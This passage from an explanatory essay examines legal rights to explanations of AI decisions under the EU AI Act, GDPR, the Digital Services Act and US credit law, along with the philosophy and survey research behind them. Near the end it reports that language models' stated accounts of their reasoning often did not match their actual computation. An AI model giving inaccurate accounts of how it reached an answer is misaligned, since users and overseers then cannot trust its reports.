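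The EU's AI Act adds another right and another exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also applies when a human made the decision with the AI's help.

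The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or help authorities grant, cut or reclaim welfare benefits, but the entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank customer could therefore use Article 86 to demand the main elements of a decision to refuse a loan but not of a decision to block a payment, even if similar models produced both. Rotterdam's welfare model would probably have been on the list, because the entry on benefits has no exception for fraud detection.

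It is unclear when this right begins. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. A few days before that date, the EU amended the Act. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves Article 86's start date unchanged but postpones to 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which of the listed systems count as high-risk. Article 86 therefore formally applies already, but it depends on rules that are not yet in effect. A court might still enforce it before December 2027, though people would be unwise to count on that. Systems already in use by that date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

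Even then, Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have little practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. BEUC, which represents Europe's consumer organisations, is more hopeful in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) and treats the two rights as complementary. It wants companies to give explanations without being asked, with enough detail for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to a regulator. If a company refuses to explain, BEUC wants it to say why within a short deadline.

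### Feeds, and American credit

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and say why some matter more than others. The description is general, so a platform can comply without telling users why a particular post came first in their feed. It also doesn't have to publish numerical weights, though X did so in August 2026.

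Where a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, Article 27 also requires it to make the choice easy to reach. This part has proved easier to enforce. After the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, an Amsterdam court ordered the company in October 2025 to give Dutch users a simple and lasting way to choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The court could do this without deciding whether anyone understood the ranking.

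People have a stronger right to an explanation when a platform restricts their own posts than when they are only viewers, because Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to give them a specific statement of reasons. In July 2024, the Dutch user Danny Mekić won two cases against X, one of them under the GDPR, after the company made his account harder to find without telling him.

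The United States has no general right of this kind, but it has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, someone who is refused credit can get the specific, principal reasons. Under the implementing regulation, failing to reach the lender's required score isn't a sufficient reason, and the official commentary advises against listing more than four reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders aren't excused from giving reasons because their algorithms are too complex to explain. Lenders therefore need a way to turn a score into reasons, and the available methods have all the weaknesses of feature attribution.

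The duty to give reasons doesn't normally cover a card declined at a till, because the regulation excludes most refusals to authorise a purchase. The duty is in the statute itself, so it survived the Bureau's withdrawal of 67 guidance documents in May 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed that lending rules should no longer count as discrimination under the Act solely because they affect groups unequally. The proposal would not change the duty to give reasons, but it would weaken the legal force of an audit like the invented bank's, which found a gap that no individual reason could have revealed.

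From 1 January 2027, California will require many businesses to explain, on request, how automated technology reached a significant decision about someone. Businesses may withhold trade secrets and information that would weaken their defences against fraud. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks hold.

The table shows whether the person affected can demand an explanation under each law:

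| | Suggested video | Blocked payment | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Rarely, since one video seldom has a serious effect | Yes, if a machine alone decided and the effect is serious | Only if a company uses the answer to decide about someone |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No, if the system detects financial fraud | Only if an organisation uses it for a purpose on the list |
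| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | A general description | No | Probably not |
| US credit law | No | Usually not | Only if a lender uses it to refuse credit |

The viewer gets a description without asking, despite having the least at stake in a single output, while the cardholder may have to prove that no human took part in the refusal and that it did serious harm.

### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

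*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, reports on two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems, the most accurate of which could explain the least, and voted on which to use in four situations. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme. Jurors who wanted explanations thought people could learn from them to improve their prospects, and staff could use them to find bias.

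Nussberger, Luo and colleagues found a similar tension in seven studies with 2,475 people, published as *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Participants considered it most important to understand an AI system when the stakes were high and the resource it allocated was scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy under those same conditions.

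By contrast, in a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), only about one person in ten put accuracy ahead of explanation. More than half wanted explanations in some or all cases even if the decisions became less accurate, and about a quarter wanted humans to make the decisions. The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. The survey questions were about AI decisions in general, whereas the jurors had a particular stroke patient to think about and could see how many more mistakes they would have to accept to get an explanation.

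The two institutes repeated the survey for a 2025 report and found strong support for a remedy that doesn't require this choice. About two-thirds of people said procedures for appealing against an AI's decision would make them more comfortable with the technology.

All these studies asked people to assume that more explanation means less accuracy. Rudin argues that the loss of accuracy may be small for data such as payments and debts. The studies also assumed that the explanation would be true, and none offered jurors a convincing explanation that misdescribed the system, although people often get one in practice.

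### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London defends the jurors' preference in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it helps. They were justified because patients who took the drugs did better. Many other treatments had a persuasive theory behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, testing whether a system gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it gets them.

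A well-known case seems to count against this. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals had given them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma. The researchers noticed the rule because they could read that model.

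London can reply that the model accurately predicted deaths under the existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision that nobody had tested. This is a fair reply, but it means that besides checking how well a model predicts on old records, someone also has to test what happens when people act on its output. A readable model may reveal the danger before a trial harms anyone.

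The comparison with medicines also depends on how medicines are regulated. At a University of Toronto event, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the philosopher Boris Babic argued that patients trust drugs they don't understand because regulators have made sure that someone examined them properly. Fraud models go into use without anything like a drug trial. Doctors also prescribe drugs for the patient's benefit, and the patient can decline them, whereas a bank blocks a payment largely to protect itself from losses.

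Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that scientists should trust learned models only where they can check the output independently, and that where they can, they have little need for explanations. Astronomers can't visit a black hole to check their pictures, for example, but they can compare a model's output with results from other methods. A bank can establish how many of its approved payments were fraudulent, because the victims complain. It can't establish how many refused payments were honest unless it investigates, so by this standard London's argument is weakest for the mistakes that harm honest customers.

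### Contesting decisions and planning ahead

Kate Vredenburgh gives the main philosophical case for explanations in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She starts from the fact that people spend much of their lives under institutions they can't easily leave, such as employers, banks and welfare offices. People have a strong interest in looking after themselves there, which Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. To do this, they need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan. They also need to know how an institution applied the rules to them so that they can object to mistakes or unfair treatment. If an institution can provide this knowledge without an unreasonable burden, she argues, people have a right to it.

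The argument doesn't require anyone to understand a billion parameters. A customer who learns that her bank distrusts large payments from new phones can make the next one from her old phone, and can tell the bank that the new one is hers. The argument also applies when average results are good, because a bank that wrongly refuses only one honest payment in a thousand still leaves that customer with no idea what to do.

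In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people information and then leaves them to protect themselves, although most have neither the time nor the expertise. Someone with a frozen account mainly wants access to the money. In Australia, people who could see how Robodebt had calculated their debts still couldn't get the scheme stopped. This is a strong argument against relying on explanations alone, but a weaker one against giving them, because even a lawyer or a consumer group acting for the customer needs to know what to dispute.

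Fraud is a harder problem for Vredenburgh's argument because thieves can also use explanations to plan. A bank that publishes its rules in advance helps every thief who reads them. Telling one customer afterwards which fact stopped her payment is less risky, because a thief in her position would learn about only one attempt. The bank can reduce that risk further by naming the kind of evidence that would clear the payment instead of the fact that raised the score.

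### Do people explain themselves any better?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues ask whether critics of black boxes apply a double standard. People accept a judge's reasons, stated in terms of beliefs and aims, and don't demand a record of the judge's brain activity, although much of what shaped the decision may be hidden even from the judge. Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is unfair to require more of a machine, and that AI should be explained in the way that people explain themselves to each other.

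The best-known evidence that people misreport their own reasons is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the researchers suggested that position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

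In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs made them more likely to say "Tide". They explained their choice by saying that it was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible cause for their behaviour, much as a stranger would, rather than observing the actual cause.

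The hint experiments on language models had the same design, but the researchers used very different influences. We therefore can't use the numbers to rank people against machines, even though the models may look better than the shoppers because they acknowledged some of the planted clues.

The shoppers' explanations in the stocking experiment may be more accurate than they seem. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right, comparing each with the one before. Position would then have affected the choice only through those comparisons, and a shopper who said the last pair seemed better made would have correctly reported the final step of the decision.

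Even if people are as opaque as Nisbett and Wilson thought, we have reasons to treat them differently from AI systems. A bank manager who refuses a payment can answer further questions, look at a document and change the decision. She can also lose her job for lying about her reasons. A court can hold her to the reasons she gives and check whether she applies them to the next customer, even without a perfect account of what went on in her head. A chatbot can also answer questions, but it faces no penalty for a false answer, and in the experiments described earlier, its account of how it reached an answer often didn't match its calculation.

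Mistakes can also do more harm when several banks use the same model, because a customer refused by one may be refused by all. Suppose that three banks each wrongly refuse 2% of honest customers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse about 8 honest customers in a million. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at each bank, all three will refuse 20,000 in a million.

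Zerilli and colleagues could accept this without giving up their argument, because a single model is much easier to test than a thousand bank employees. An auditor can run the model twice on the same case with one fact changed, and a single correction fixes the mistake everywhere the model is used. The danger of repeated error is therefore a better argument for audits than for individual explanations. Questions about responsibility should go to the people who chose the model and decided what to do with its output.

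### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

An explanation accounts for a model's output, while a justification tells people why it was right to act on that output. Babic illustrated the difference with a judge who refuses a prisoner parole and a clerk who reports that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. A rule about shirts might match the judge's decisions perfectly without being a reason to keep anyone in prison. The Schwartz Reisman Institute adds that technical details of a model may help its developers, but doctors and patients often want to know that someone has tested it properly and that it behaves reliably.

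Suppose a model gives a 2,000-euro payment a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If the bank puts the harm of blocking an honest payment at 20 euros, the earlier cost formula sets its threshold at about 1%, so it will refuse the payment. If the payment is someone's salary and blocking it means unpaid rent, the bank might put the harm at 500 euros instead. The threshold would then be 20% and the payment would go through. An explanation of the model's 5% estimate would be the same in both cases. The customer may really be objecting to the bank's 20-euro figure, which no method for explaining models would reveal.

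A justification also has to cover how often the system is wrong, whether some groups suffer more of its mistakes, and what happens to people who object, none of which a single case can show. A bank can provide most of this information even if nobody can interpret its model. Robodebt's calculation could not be justified, even though it was easy to explain. An explanation is still a useful part of a justification because it can reveal that a decision rests on false information or on a factor the law forbids using, such as nationality.

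### A video, a salary and a wrong answer

Hardly anyone would say that YouTube owes them a reason for recommending one dull video. A friend who recommends a film can't always say why either, so the double-standard argument works well here. London's argument is weaker than it first appears, because a recommender may be reliable at keeping people watching, and a viewer may not share that aim. Viewers can reasonably demand to know what the system tries to achieve and to have controls that change it. Article 27 partly meets both demands.

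Suppose a bank freezes a woman's first salary from a new employer because the payment resembles stolen money passing through her account. Her rent is due on Friday. It doesn't help her that the model is right in most cases, and she can't plan around a rule she has never heard of. If the bank says that it doesn't recognise the employer, she can send her contract within the hour. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest in cases like this. The less a bank can explain, the stronger its duty to offer her a fast and fair appeal. Even if the law forbids it to give a reason, it can have somebody review her evidence quickly and release enough money for the rent.

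The chatbot that wrongly calls two medicines safe hasn't made a decision about the person who asked, so the legal rights to an explanation mostly don't apply. An explanation would also do little good, because the developer usually can't give a complete one and the chatbot's own may be invented. London's standard fits this case best. The user needs published error rates, a source to check and a system that someone has tested on many such questions. A pharmacist who made the same mistake might not be able to explain it either, but would have to answer to a regulator and perhaps to a court.

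The answer changes when a chatbot gives false information about a person. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had murdered two of his children, mixing this with true details such as his home town. Noyb relied on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate rather than its right to an explanation. It asked for OpenAI to delete the false output and change its model.
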